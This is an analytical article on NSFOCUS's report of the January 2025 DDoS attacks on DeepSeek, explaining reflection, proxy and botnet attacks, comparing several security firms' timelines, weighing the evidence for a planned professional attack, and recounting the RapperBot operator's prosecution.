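# NSFOCUS's Analysis of the January 2025 Cyberattacks on DeepSeek

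## NSFOCUS, DeepSeek and how a denial-of-service attack works

NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* is a short English-language analysis of cyberattacks on DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. NSFOCUS, a Chinese seller of network security products, published it on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad. The attacks were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a service so much traffic that real users cannot reach it. NSFOCUS gave the start times of the attacks it had detected between 20 and 28 January, the addresses they hit, the methods, and the three countries with the largest shares of the attacking machines. It described the attacks as "likely a well-planned and organized cyberattack executed by a professional team". It said the attackers were overseas but did not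 name them.

### The company

Jiye Shen and several partners founded NSFOCUS (绿盟科技 in Chinese) in 2000, according to the company's *Management Team* page. Its shares have traded on Shenzhen's ChiNext board since 29 January 2014, according to the company profile *NSFOCUS Technologies Group Co., Ltd*. Its half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), lists customers in government, finance, telecommunications, energy, transport, education and health. In a November 2025 press release about an award from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, NSFOCUS says it has more than 4,000 employees and headquarters in Beijing and Santa Clara, California, and that it protects over a quarter of the Fortune Global 500.

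NSFOCUS sells protection against the kind of attack it described. The half-year report lists ADS, an anti-denial-of-service system, among the company's main products. NSFOCUS has also connected one of its own tools, an assistant that sorts data by sensitivity, to DeepSeek's models. *Now Released*, NSFOCUS's summary of DDoS attacks in 2025, calls the DeepSeek case a "key example" of precise attacks on AI services. News of skilled attackers targeting AI companies is good for this business. That is no reason to doubt the timestamps, but it is a reason to treat the company's adjectives with more caution than its measurements.

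The Chinese state also has a stake in the company. A cybersecurity fund of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group held 7.00% of the shares in September 2025, according to 绿盟科技's shareholding notice, *关于股东减持股份实施情况公告* (2025). In July 2026, funds tied to the same group nominated three candidates for the nine-seat board, according to the minutes in 绿盟科技's *第五届董事会第八次临时会议决议公告* (2026). Neither fact shows that the state was involved in the analysis, but the stake is relevant where NSFOCUS turns from network data to what it calls the "international AI technology game".

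### The trouble at DeepSeek

DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and said it performed on a par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download R1 under a permissive licence. DeepSeek also made it available that day on its website and through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to access the model. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of the free chart in the US App Store on Monday 27 January, ahead of ChatGPT. American technology shares fell sharply that day. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*.

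The next events carry two dates because Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of New York in January. Just after midnight on the 28th in Beijing was still the morning of the 27th in New York. DeepSeek's status log and NSFOCUS's timestamps both use Beijing time.

DeepSeek had already had one outage on 27 January, which lasted about two hours and ended at 16:43 Beijing time, according to *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) from IsDown, a service that copies other companies' status pages. At 21:33, DeepSeek opened a new incident in the status log for its website and API (DeepSeek, 2025). For almost three hours, it reported only that it was investigating. Then, at 00:19 on 28 January (11:19 a.m. on the 27th in New York), DeepSeek announced that it was temporarily limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in.

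NSFOCUS put this announcement at 00:06, but the log's entry for that time is another update on the continuing investigation. The copy of the log at IsDown (2025) has the announcement at 16:19 UTC, which is 00:19 in Beijing. The thirteen-minute error does not change the order of events.

DeepSeek never specified the kind of attack or who was behind it, as TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) noted. SiliconANGLE raised the possibility that a rush of new users caused part of the trouble. For a while, only people with a mainland Chinese phone number could register, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. The newspaper's reporter tried the API platform on the morning of Wednesday, 29 January, and found a maintenance notice.

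Service came back in stages. DeepSeek repeated its notice about attacks at 17:07 on 28 January, a minute after logging a fix. It logged further fixes on 31 January and 1 February and closed the incident at 14:49 on 8 February. The incident stayed open for almost twelve days, but the service was not necessarily down all that time. TechTarget wrote on 31 January that the disruption had lasted several days and that access had only recently returned for some users. DeepSeek later removed the warning banner and let new users sign up again, according to Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*.

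### How a name leads to an address

NSFOCUS identified the targets by their Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, which it linked to three domain names: www.deepseek.com for the main site, chat.deepseek.com for the chatbot and api.deepseek.com for the API. Computers send data to IP addresses, which in their older and still common form are four numbers separated by dots. The domain name system translates the names people use into these addresses.

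When someone opens chat.deepseek.com, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up the IP addresses of domain names. The resolver queries the name servers responsible for deepseek.com, whose records DeepSeek controls, and returns the IP address. It keeps a copy for a set time so that it can answer the next user faster. The browser then uses the address to contact the chatbot.

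This lookup has to be open to the public because a browser needs a site's address before it can connect. Rossow (2014), in *Amplification Hell*, estimated from scans made in 2013 that about 7.8 million resolvers answered queries from anyone. Anyone, including an attacker, can therefore quickly find the current address of a public service. If the owner moves the service and updates the record, lookups return the new address once stored copies of the old one expire. An owner can also give different answers in different regions. NSFOCUS wrote of DeepSeek's "domestic" address, which suggests that users inside and outside China did not all get the same one.

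### Three ways to flood a service

NSFOCUS named only one type of attack, reflection. XLab, the threat-research laboratory of the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, said in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) that the attackers used reflection first, then HTTP proxy attacks, then botnets. These attacks overload different parts of a service, and a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

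A reflection attack uses up the victim's bandwidth, the amount of data its connection can carry each second. It relies on UDP, a simple method of sending data in which the receiving server does not check that the sender's address is genuine. The attacker sends small requests to public servers but gives the victim's address as the sender's, which is called spoofing, so the servers send their replies to the victim. These servers are called reflectors, and their owners usually have nothing to do with the attack. NSFOCUS reported four kinds of reflector in the DeepSeek case: NTP, which normally gives out the time; SSDP, which helps devices on a network find one another; CLDAP, which serves directory lookups; and Memcached, which stores data that websites need quickly.

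The victim sees the reflectors' addresses, not the attacker's. Rossow points out that one person with a single internet connection can use reflectors to produce an attack that arrives from a great many places. The attacker does, however, need a network that lets packets out with a false return address. Rossow cites a count showing that a quarter of the independently run networks on the internet allowed this in July 2013.

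Reflected traffic is fairly easy to recognise. *Reflections on reflection (attacks)*, by Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects web traffic, explains that the packets in a reflected flood share the same source port, a number that shows which kind of service sent them. Normal incoming traffic rarely has this pattern. A chatbot's web server can safely discard thousands of clock readings it never requested, but filtering at the server doesn't help if the line leading to it is already full. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), therefore advises victims to work with their upstream internet providers, who can drop the traffic earlier. One option it lists is a "blackhole", which in its simplest form discards all traffic sent to an address. This protects the rest of the network but takes the service offline, as the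 attacker intended.

An HTTP proxy attack targets the servers behind the connection. HTTP is the protocol of web requests, and a web request normally begins with an exchange of messages in both directions, so the attacker cannot use a false return address. Instead, the attacker sends the requests through proxies, intermediary machines that forward traffic under their own addresses. To the victim, the traffic looks like many people loading pages or trying to log in. Each request takes up a connection, some processor time and perhaps one of a limited number of database sessions, and when these run out the site stalls even though its line has spare capacity. The defender cannot discard a whole class of packets, because malicious and legitimate requests have the same form. It has to judge by behaviour, such as how often an address returns, and blocking the wrong address shuts out a real user.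 XLab told Global Times that the move to this method made defence much harder. DeepSeek's limit on registrations would have reduced the load on its servers, but could have done nothing against reflected packets, which fill the line whether or not the login page is open.

A botnet is a network of infected devices that can send different kinds of attack traffic. NCSC Ireland's *User Datagram Protocol (UDP) Based Denial-of-Service (DoS) Attack* explains that an operator directs the infected computers and other devices through a command-and-control server. The operator may order a crude flood that fills the victim's bandwidth or a stream of web requests that exhausts its servers. According to NSFOCUS, the new botnets it found in 2025 mostly send web requests. A crude flood is easier to filter because it has a recognisable pattern. Web requests from thousands of household devices come from real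 addresses, which may also belong to the victim's customers. Many operators rent out their botnets for a fixed time and fee, a trade known as DDoS-for-hire or "booter" services, and the renter needs little skill.

### What amplification adds

Reflection would be a poor weapon if the replies were no bigger than the requests. Many are far bigger. The amplification factor measures the gain:

amplification factor = bytes of content in the reply ÷ bytes of content in the request

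CISA took most of its published factors from Rossow's measurements and added others later. By these factors, 10 megabits per second of spoofed requests to each of the four services in the NSFOCUS analysis would produce the following amounts of traffic.

| Service | Factor published by CISA | 10 megabits per second becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 556.9 | about 5.6 gigabits per second |
| SSDP | 30.8 | about 0.3 gigabits per second |
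| CLDAP | 56 to 70 | about 0.6 to 0.7 gigabits per second |
| Memcached | 10,000 to 51,000 | 100 to 510 gigabits per second |

NTP can amplify traffic by a factor of 556.9, so 10 megabits of requests can produce 5,569 megabits of responses, or roughly 5.6 gigabits. An ordinary home connection could supply the 10 megabits.

The factors for NTP and SSDP date from 2013 and are averages over all the servers that answered Rossow's scans. An attacker who uses only the servers with the highest factors gets more amplification. The top tenth of NTP servers in those scans had an average factor of 4,670, which would turn the same 10 megabits into almost 47 gigabits. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives a maximum of 5,500 for one type of request.

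The figure would be lower after accounting for headers, the addressing information on every packet, which the factor leaves out. Rossow's NTP requests had 8 bytes of content each, and standard headers add 28 more, so most of the attacker's 10 megabits would go on headers. The average NTP factor would then yield about 1.2 gigabits of reply content instead of 5.6. Suitable reflectors have probably also become scarcer, which would lower the figure further. Rossow estimated 1.45 million usable NTP servers in 2013, whereas NETSCOUT's *DDoS Attack Vectors*, a table from a company that monitors such attacks, lists 6,935 for the first half of 2024. The two counts may not use the same method, but the gap is very wide. NETSCOUT still counted about 528,000 attacks that used NTP in those six months.

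Whether 5.6 gigabits per second is a lot depends on the target. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the attacks on network capacity that Cloudflare (2026) blocked were below 1 gigabit per second. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Record-breaking 5.6 Tbps DDoS attack and global DDoS trends for 2024 Q4*, reported a record for late 2024 of 5.6 terabits per second, a thousand times the NTP example. NSFOCUS did not publish the volume of any attack on DeepSeek, so those attacks can't be compared with these figures.

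## What NSFOCUS recorded and how it compares with other firms' records

NSFOCUS recorded seven waves of attack on DeepSeek, counting each continuous attack on one address as a wave. It timed the start of every wave to the second but reported durations and methods only for groups of waves.

| Target | Start of each wave (Beijing time) | Average length | Main reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, at 60.204.193.34 | 20 January, 23:21:31; 25 January, 11:18:21 | over 1 hour | NTP, SSDP |
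| API, at 1.94.179.165 | 25 January, 15:33:31; 26 January, 13:12:44; 27 January, 18:09:45 | 35 minutes | NTP, Memcached |
| Main site, API and chatbot, after DeepSeek changed addresses | 28 January, 13:12:56 and 15:01:44 | over 30 minutes | NTP, CLDAP |

In its entry for 28 January, NSFOCUS named three services but gave only two start times, so each wave may have hit one service or all of them. NSFOCUS said DeepSeek had moved its main domestic address from 1.94.179.165 to 60.204.2.236 after announcing the attacks. NSFOCUS had earlier listed the old address as the API's, so the main site and the API probably shared it. It is unclear whether the chatbot moved too.

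The averages add up to at least four and three-quarter hours of attack over nearly eight days. No recorded wave was under way when DeepSeek's long outage began. The last wave before that outage started at 18:09 on 27 January. The three API waves averaged 35 minutes, or 105 minutes in all, so this one could not have lasted longer than that and ended before 20:00. DeepSeek opened its incident at 21:33, and the next wave NSFOCUS recorded began at 13:12 on the 28th. The shorter outage earlier on the 27th, from about 14:40 to 16:43, also fell between waves. Unless the reflection attacks did damage that appeared hours later, both outages came from attacks that NSFOCUS did not report, the rush of new users, or both.

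Two of the waves started at almost the same time of day, 13:12:44 on 26 January and 13:12:56 on 28 January. If start times were random through the day, the chance of any two out of seven being that close would be about 1 in 170. Someone may have used a timer, but it is easy to find coincidences in a list of times, and NSFOCUS drew no conclusion from this one.

NSFOCUS also gave the three largest sources of what it called "attack infrastructure": the United States with 20%, the United Kingdom with 17% and Australia with 9%. If NSFOCUS could locate all of the remaining 54%, it came from at least six more countries, since none of them can have had more than 9%. NSFOCUS did not say whether the percentages count addresses, traffic or something else. In a reflection attack, the visible sources are the servers that reflect the traffic, which limits what the percentages can show about the attackers.

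### The missing measurements

NSFOCUS did not publish the traffic volume, the number of reflectors, the raw data or any account of how it detected the attacks. Without the volume, nobody outside the company can tell whether a 35-minute wave was large enough to threaten DeepSeek's connection. The observations end at 19:00 on 28 January, before DeepSeek's API had fully recovered. NSFOCUS published three days later, after XLab had described a botnet attack in the early hours of 30 January.

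NSFOCUS published two more figures after American investigators took control of the botnet RapperBot in August 2025. Its *US Officials Claim to Have Gained Control of the RapperBot* put the peak traffic of RapperBot's attack on DeepSeek above "TB level", and the most connection requests in one day at 139,405. A terabyte is an amount of data, not a rate, so NSFOCUS probably meant a terabit per second. That would be a very large attack, since NSFOCUS's summary of 2025 gave 2.6 terabits per second as the year's peak. The daily count works out at fewer than two requests a second, a negligible load for a chatbot with a worldwide audience. Perhaps it includes only what NSFOCUS's own sensors logged. Both figures concern the botnet and can't fill the gaps in the record of the seven waves.

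NSFOCUS evidently held more data than it released. In November 2025, NSFOCUS (2025) announced that its researcher Lan Xing had presented, at a security conference in Thailand, an analysis of the traffic from a large attack on an AI model platform. The announcement does not name the platform or give any measurements.

### How NSFOCUS may have seen the attacks

NSFOCUS credited the observations to its "Global Threat Hunting System" but did not describe it. An earlier NSFOCUS article about a different type of reflector, *DHDiscover reflection attacks can magnify nearly 200 times of the attack 1*, contains a possible clue. For that article, the company used a "threat capture system" made up of honeypots, decoy machines that pose as vulnerable servers and log what attackers send them. The busiest honeypot captured 900,000 packets in a day. NSFOCUS has not said whether the two systems are related.

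Honeypots would explain most of what NSFOCUS published. An attacker looking for reflectors mistakes the decoy for a real NTP server and sends it requests with DeepSeek's address as the false return address. The decoy can then log the victim's address, the type of reflector, and the times of the first and last requests. It cannot measure the traffic arriving at DeepSeek or count the other reflectors, and NSFOCUS gave neither figure. Honeypots would explain the country shares less well, because one decoy does not record where the other reflectors in an attack are. NSFOCUS may have taken the shares from another source, such as internet providers' traffic records, or the shares may describe the locations of its own decoys.

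Different types of sensor detect different attacks. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten sets of attack data from universities and companies, covering 2019 to mid-2023. Some came from honeypots, which record a reflection attack only if the attacker chooses them as reflectors. Others came from companies that monitor traffic on its way to the victim. These companies can detect every kind of attack, but only on the networks they monitor. The rest came from "network telescopes", large blocks of unused addresses that receive victims' replies when an attacker fakes return addresses at random. Telescopes generally miss reflection attacks, because the return address in those attacks is the victim's.

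Two honeypot networks and two network telescopes recorded about 28.5 million targets between them, counting one address on one day as a target. Only 0.55% of these appeared in all four records, partly because honeypots and telescopes detect different kinds of attack. But the two honeypot networks detect the same kind, and each still missed more than 40% of the other's targets. NETSCOUT checked the targets against a portion of its own alerts and could confirm between 2% and 6% of those in each record.

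Part of the reason is that a honeypot records only attacks that use the services it imitates. One of the two networks recorded more attacks through CLDAP, for example, and the other more through an old test service called CHARGEN. This could explain why XLab named only SSDP and NTP reflectors in the DeepSeek case while NSFOCUS also listed CLDAP and Memcached. It could also explain a more important gap, since a honeypot posing as an NTP server would never record HTTP proxy attacks, which do not use reflectors.

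Even the number of waves depends on how long a pause must last before an attack counts as over, and NSFOCUS did not publish the limit it used. Hiesgen and colleagues list this limit for two honeypot networks, 60 minutes for one and 15 for the other. Two bursts half an hour apart would count as one attack under the first limit and two under the second. NSFOCUS's seven waves might therefore have been five or ten in another firm's records.

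Other firms leave out such details too. Hiesgen and colleagues also reviewed 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks, including one by NSFOCUS, and found that even the most detailed did not clearly explain how the company had identified attacks.

### The timelines of XLab and 360

XLab has described its equipment more fully, listing on its website traffic summaries from routers, an archive of domain name lookups, a honeypot system and a system for finding and tracking botnets. It did not say which of these it used for DeepSeek, but this range of sources would help explain why it reported attacks that NSFOCUS did not.

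XLab told Global Times on 29 January that the attacks had come in three phases. It saw suspected HTTP proxy attacks on five days between 3 and 13 January. On 20 January and from 22 to 26 January, attackers reflected traffic through SSDP and NTP servers and also launched a small number of HTTP proxy attacks. The number of attacks surged on 27 and 28 January, when HTTP proxy attacks became the main method, peaking between 03:00 and 04:00 on the 28th. These attacks were still going on on the 29th, from hundreds to thousands of IP addresses, mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China.

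At 03:00 on the 28th, XLab also began to see large numbers of automated attempts to guess passwords. Password guessing is a way to break into accounts, not a DDoS attack, though it adds to the load on a login page. All the addresses were in the United States, but half were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user anywhere appear to be at the exit's location. XLab thought the guessing might be connected with DeepSeek's restriction on foreign phone numbers, which had begun less than three hours earlier. In February, XLab's parent company, Qi An Xin (also written Qianxin), repeated in its company magazine that the guessing came from the United States, but did not mention the VPNs (Qianxin, 2025).

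In early February, the Chinese security company 360 gave Global Times' Chinese-language edition its own three-phase account of the attacks, which it said was based on its monitoring. According to 360, the attackers first used light HTTP proxy attacks, then added reflection attacks through NTP, SSDP and CLDAP servers from 20 January. Heavy HTTP proxy attacks began around midday on 27 January and continued into the early hours of the 28th, when they affected the stability of the service and DeepSeek urgently changed its address. Botnets joined in the early hours of the 30th. The number of attack commands that 360 captured rose sharply within three hours, and DeepSeek had to add another address.

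| Date in January | NSFOCUS | XLab | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 13 | nothing reported | suspected HTTP proxy attacks on the 3rd, 4th, 6th, 7th and 13th | light HTTP proxy attacks, undated |
| 20 | one wave of reflection | reflection | reflection begins |
| 22 to 24 | nothing reported | reflection, a few HTTP proxy attacks | no daily detail |
| 25 and 26 | three waves of reflection | reflection, a few HTTP proxy attacks | no daily detail |
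| 27 | one wave of reflection, at 18:09 | mainly HTTP proxy attacks | heavy HTTP proxy attacks from midday |
| 28 | two waves of reflection, at 13:12 and 15:01 | mainly HTTP proxy attacks, password guessing | heavy HTTP proxy attacks into the early hours |
| 30 | after its observations end | two botnets | two botnets |

### Agreement on reflection, disagreement on the rest

There is good evidence that DeepSeek faced reflection attacks from 20 January, the day it released R1. NSFOCUS, XLab and 360 all give that start date and name NTP and SSDP servers as reflectors. NSFOCUS's account was probably not copied from XLab's, which came out two days earlier, because it includes target addresses and start times to the second, which XLab's account in Global Times does not. The independence of 360's account is harder to judge because it appeared last and has few exact figures, but it includes some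 details that are absent from XLab's, such as the CLDAP reflectors and the midday start on 27 January.

The records differ most for 27 and 28 January, when DeepSeek's service was failing. NSFOCUS reported three waves of reflection attacks on those days and no HTTP proxy attacks. XLab and 360 both reported HTTP proxy attacks as the main threat, and XLab considered them more effective than reflection attacks, which it said were easier to filter out. These accounts can all be true, since XLab described a change in the main method, so some reflection attacks may have continued, and NSFOCUS never claimed to have seen everything. But the timing fits XLab's and 360's accounts better. Heavy HTTP proxy attacks from midday on the 27th into the next morning would cover both outages, while NSFOCUS's waves coincide with neither. If the two firms are right, NSFOCUS documented a real but secondary part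 of the attack and missed the part that did most of the harm. However, a surge of genuine users would have looked much the same to DeepSeek's servers, and neither firm published the data needed to distinguish it from an HTTP proxy attack.

The firms also disagree about when the attacks began. NSFOCUS described them as following R1's release, but XLab dated the first ones to 3 January, seventeen days before the release. The evidence for those early attacks is thin. XLab saw many proxy requests trying to connect to DeepSeek and judged them "likely" attacks, but people also use proxies to collect data in bulk or hide their location, so some of that traffic may have been harmless. Like XLab, 360 placed light HTTP proxy attacks before the reflection attacks, but it gave no dates for them.

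XLab's statements conflict on which attack method came first. On 29 January it put HTTP proxy attacks first and reflection second. The next day an XLab expert told Global Times that reflection had come "at first" and that large numbers of HTTP proxy attacks had joined only on Tuesday the 28th, a day later than in the previous account. Qianxin printed both orders in the same magazine article, with reflection first in the introduction and HTTP proxy attacks first in the dated list of phases. The list is more reliable because it is more specific and matches 360's account. The expert may have left out the uncertain early attacks to simplify the story into one of steady escalation. With those attacks included, the attackers started with HTTP proxy attacks, which are harder to block, switched to reflection for a week and then went back.

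### The botnets of 30 January

The botnet attack is outside the period NSFOCUS covered, and most of what is known about it comes from XLab. The two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, both descend from Mirai, malicious software that takes over cameras, routers and other connected devices, and whose source code leaked in 2016. XLab told Global Times that the botnets attacked in two waves, at 01:00 and 02:00 on 30 January, using 118 ports (numbered channels on a server) on 16 control servers. These figures describe the servers used to control the botnets, not how many infected devices took part or how much traffic they sent.

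The same caution applies to XLab's most striking figure, a more than hundredfold rise in attack commands since 28 January. One command can set off a great deal of traffic or very little, and XLab did not give the number of commands before or after the rise. XLab saw the botnets join only on 30 January, so the starting number may have been very low, and a hundredfold rise could mean only a few hundred commands. For comparison, XLab reported that HailBot alone issued thousands of commands on an average day.

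XLab estimated RapperBot's size by counting the addresses of infected devices that contacted its own servers. These devices look for their control servers under a set of 32 domain names, and XLab's *Botnets Never Die* explains that in April 2024 the lab registered several names the operators had left unclaimed. The count peaked at over 50,000 addresses in the most recent month of the study. This is an estimate for the whole botnet at a later date, so it can't be used as the number of devices that attacked DeepSeek. The study also dates the DeepSeek attack to February 2025, although XLab had reported it on 30 January. The February date is probably a mistake, because the study elsewhere places the attack in the Spring Festival holiday, which fits the January date.

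Other firms added little independent evidence. *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025), by the Chinese security company Antiy, examines the malicious software but relies on XLab's monitoring for the botnets' part in the attack. When NSFOCUS finally described the botnet attack in 2025, it reported 16 control servers and more than 100 ports, the same as XLab's count. It also said that DeepSeek had been forced to add an address, as 360 had reported. But NSFOCUS assigned all the servers to RapperBot, while XLab's count covered RapperBot and HailBot together. NSFOCUS did not say where its figures came from, so it may have repeated XLab's figures rather than confirmed them.

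## Does the evidence show a planned attack by a professional team?

NSFOCUS based its conclusions on four observations:

1. The attacks came at moments of success for DeepSeek, beginning on the day it released R1.
2. The attackers chose DeepSeek's core services: the API, the chatbot and the main site.
3. When DeepSeek changed its address, they quickly attacked the new one.
4. The attacking machines were in many countries, with the largest shares in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

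NSFOCUS concluded from the timing, the targets and the attackers' pursuit of DeepSeek that a professional team had probably planned the attack. Its only evidence that the attackers were overseas is that the attacking machines were in foreign countries. NSFOCUS at first described the planning as "likely" but dropped the word in its summary, where it called the incident "a well-planned and organized attack with clear objectives". The only evidence it added between the two statements was a list of the countries the attack came from, which does not show planning.

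A planned attack would explain all four observations, but so would several unconnected people using ordinary tools against a company that had suddenly become famous. NSFOCUS also cited the attackers' "flexible control of attack intensity", which would be better evidence of skill, but outsiders can't check it without the traffic volumes.

### Timing

The timing of the first wave is the best evidence that someone was following DeepSeek closely. The wave began at 23:21 on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the app reached the top of the American chart. XLab and 360 also dated the first reflection attacks to 20 January.

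The timing of the later attacks is weaker evidence of planning. After the first wave, NSFOCUS recorded no attacks for four and a half days, which is a strange pause for a team trying to spoil a launch, although XLab saw reflection attacks from 22 to 24 January. The other six waves NSFOCUS recorded came between 25 and 28 January, as DeepSeek became world news. Publicity attracts extortionists, people with a grudge and people who want to show off, and their separate attacks would have increased over those days without any coordination.

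Similarities between the waves could show that one group was behind them. NSFOCUS said the last two waves had basically the same characteristics as the earlier ones. But in its account, the only type of reflector that appears in every group of waves is NTP, which is too common to link one attack to another. Comparing the individual reflectors would be a better test, but NSFOCUS published no such comparison. Two waves that used the same few thousand servers probably came from the same attacker or attack service.

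The time of day shows a clearer pattern. Six of the seven waves began between 11:18 and 18:10 Beijing time. If start times were random, there would be about a 5% chance of six out of seven falling within any stretch that short. The attackers may have chosen hours when many people in China were using the service, or hours when they themselves were free, since the same stretch runs from early evening to about 2 a.m. on the American west coast. But the HTTP proxy attacks, which XLab considered more effective, peaked between 03:00 and 04:00 in Beijing, when most Chinese users were asleep. Either the attackers did not care much about Chinese working hours, or different people were behind the two kinds of attack.

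### Choice of targets

On 25 January, attackers hit the chatbot's address at 11:18 and the API's address a little over four hours later. If the same people launched both waves, they knew DeepSeek had more than one service worth attacking.

This does not show that the attackers singled out the API. The main website and the API probably shared an IP address until DeepSeek changed it. If so, someone who looked up www.deepseek.com and attacked that address would have hit the API too, perhaps without knowing it existed. The spoofed requests in a reflection attack carry the victim's IP address, not its domain name, so NSFOCUS had to infer the intended service from the domain names that pointed to that address. This uncertainty applies to all three waves that NSFOCUS described as attacks on the API. The two waves against the chatbot are better evidence of a deliberate choice because the chatbot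 had its own address, but it was also DeepSeek's best-known product.

An attacker who understood AI services could have used subtler methods. Antiy describes requests written to make a language model do far more computing than usual, so that a small number could tie up the service's processors without a large botnet. NSFOCUS reported no such requests. The reflection attacks it did report would have worked the same way against any website.

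### The change of address

NSFOCUS relied most heavily on how the attackers responded to DeepSeek's new address. In the strongest version of the argument, the attackers noticed the change, found the new address and resumed the attack the same day. That would take persistence and some attention, and it would rule out someone who had entered the old address into a tool and left it running.

But the attackers did not respond quickly to the address change, even though finding the new address takes a single lookup, usually well under a second. NSFOCUS linked the change to DeepSeek's announcement but gave no exact time, and 360 put it in the early hours of 28 January. The next wave that NSFOCUS recorded began at 13:12:56, about thirteen hours after the announcement.

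The attackers may not have noticed that DeepSeek's address had changed. A program that looks up the domain name before each attack would get the new address automatically. Two waves began at 13:12, one before the change and one after it. If a timer launched both, the attackers could have followed DeepSeek to the new address this way. Alternatively, the attackers on 28 January may have been new. DeepSeek was in headlines around the world by then, and anyone who looked up its website for the first time that afternoon would have found only the new address.

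### Where the traffic came from

The visible machines in a reflection attack are the reflectors, so NSFOCUS's figure of 20% for the United States probably means that a fifth of the reflectors were there. An attacker in any country could have used them. NSFOCUS also wrote that the attackers used servers around the world to hide their location. If so, the servers' countries don't show where the attackers were.

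Badly configured servers exist all over the world, so an attacker who works through a list of them will produce traffic from many countries without trying to. The wide geographic spread is therefore not in itself a sign of careful concealment.

Other attack methods also hide the attacker, using proxies or infected devices. Only the United States is among both XLab's five main source countries for the HTTP proxy attacks and NSFOCUS's top three. The lists differ because they cover different sets of machines, and neither shows the attackers' nationality.

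Network operators can find where a reflection attack began only by tracing the spoofed requests back from the reflectors, one network at a time. NSFOCUS mentioned a "traceability analysis", but the only result it published was the three country shares. The attackers may well have been overseas, since most potential attackers are, but these figures do not make that more likely.

### Skilled, hired or state-backed

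"Professional" can mean that the attackers were skilled, that someone paid them, or that they worked for a state. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, because a teenager with no technical knowledge can rent a botnet from an expert, and a state can use crude methods.

The attacks NSFOCUS recorded did not require much skill, because attack services sell ready-made reflection attacks. The later botnet attack may not have required much either. Antiy examined the malicious software and found that the operator of a newer version of RapperBot only has to send a number from 0 to 8. The infected devices then carry out the matching attack, from a simple flood of UDP packets to a stream of web requests. HailBot's developers increased its attack types from four to eight. A customer could have used this software to launch attacks without the skill its developers needed to write it.

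The best sign of skill is the shift that XLab and 360 reported from reflection attacks to HTTP proxy attacks, which were harder to block. An attacker who saw one method failing and switched to a better one would deserve some of NSFOCUS's praise, but neither XLab nor 360 showed that the same people used both methods.

There is better evidence that some of the attackers were for hire. An XLab expert told Global Times' Chinese-language edition that the arrival of the RapperBot and HailBot botnets meant "professional hitmen" had joined in. 360 likewise described the groups behind them as making money from DDoS services, and American prosecutors later said the same of RapperBot. But the botnets joined on 30 January, two days after NSFOCUS's last observation, so they cannot support its conclusion about the earlier waves. Even if the botnets were hired, their use doesn't show whether the customer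 was a rival, an extortionist or a bored individual. The operators may also have attacked for their own purposes, without a customer.

360's expert went further, telling the newspaper that AI companies might face "state-level" opponents and pointing to the scale and persistence of the attacks on DeepSeek. The expert also said that DDoS attacks can serve as a smokescreen for data theft. But 360 did not name a state or describe any technical link to one, and DDoS-for-hire services also sell large, sustained attacks. The expert's examples of earlier targets included gaming platforms as well as Olympic websites.

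### Antiy's political reading of the malware

When the malware HailBot runs, it prints "hail china mainland" on the infected device's console, a text screen that the owner of a router or camera would rarely see. Antiy argued that the message was an attempt to frame China and hide the malware's real origin, partly because the phrase did not follow the logic of Chinese. Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, told Global Times' Chinese-language edition that the group behind HailBot was politically hostile to China. He also said the DDoS attacks on DeepSeek had a clear political background, and compared them with earlier attacks on the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*.

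The phrase may well come from someone who does not speak Chinese, but it could just as easily be a joke, a taunt or mock praise as a false clue. It also predates the attack by almost a year, since someone first uploaded Antiy's early HailBot sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in February 2024. Antiy took its samples from its own library after XLab had named the two botnets, so they are examples of the software, not evidence collected during the attack.

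Antiy's follow-up weakens the political reading. *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* reports that many samples print messages other than the one that mentions China. One large group prints a crude joke about joining the botnet, and another prints "I just wanna look after my cats, man." Antiy thought the version with the crude joke might be an update of the one that mentions China. If so, the developers replaced their supposed attempt to frame China with a joke. The variants share some code and encryption settings, but that does not prove that the same people ran them all. Antiy acknowledged in its first analysis that botnets are hard to trace to their operators because groups reuse Mirai's leaked code.

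Antiy had more success with RapperBot. Early samples contained a link to a rap video and the account name of a singer whose videos had fewer than 500 views each. Xiao inferred from this that the group had an American cultural background. A link to an American video is weak evidence, since anyone can watch it, but six months later US prosecutors charged a man from Oregon with running the botnet. Identifying the operator still would not show who ordered the attack on DeepSeek.

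### The prosecution of RapperBot's operator

On 19 August 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska announced in *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet* that it had charged Ethan Foltz, then 22, with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the criminal complaint, Rapper Bot usually had between 65,000 and 95,000 infected devices, and its attacks commonly reached two to three terabits per second.

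Investigators traced the payment for one of the botnet's control servers to a PayPal account and then to Foltz's Gmail account, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. When agents searched Foltz's home on 6 August, he told them he was the main administrator and gave them control of the botnet, according to CyberScoop's *Officials gain control of Rapper Bot DDoS botnet* (2025). KrebsOnSecurity reported that agents arrested Foltz that day, but CyberScoop wrote that officials requested a summons instead of arresting him.

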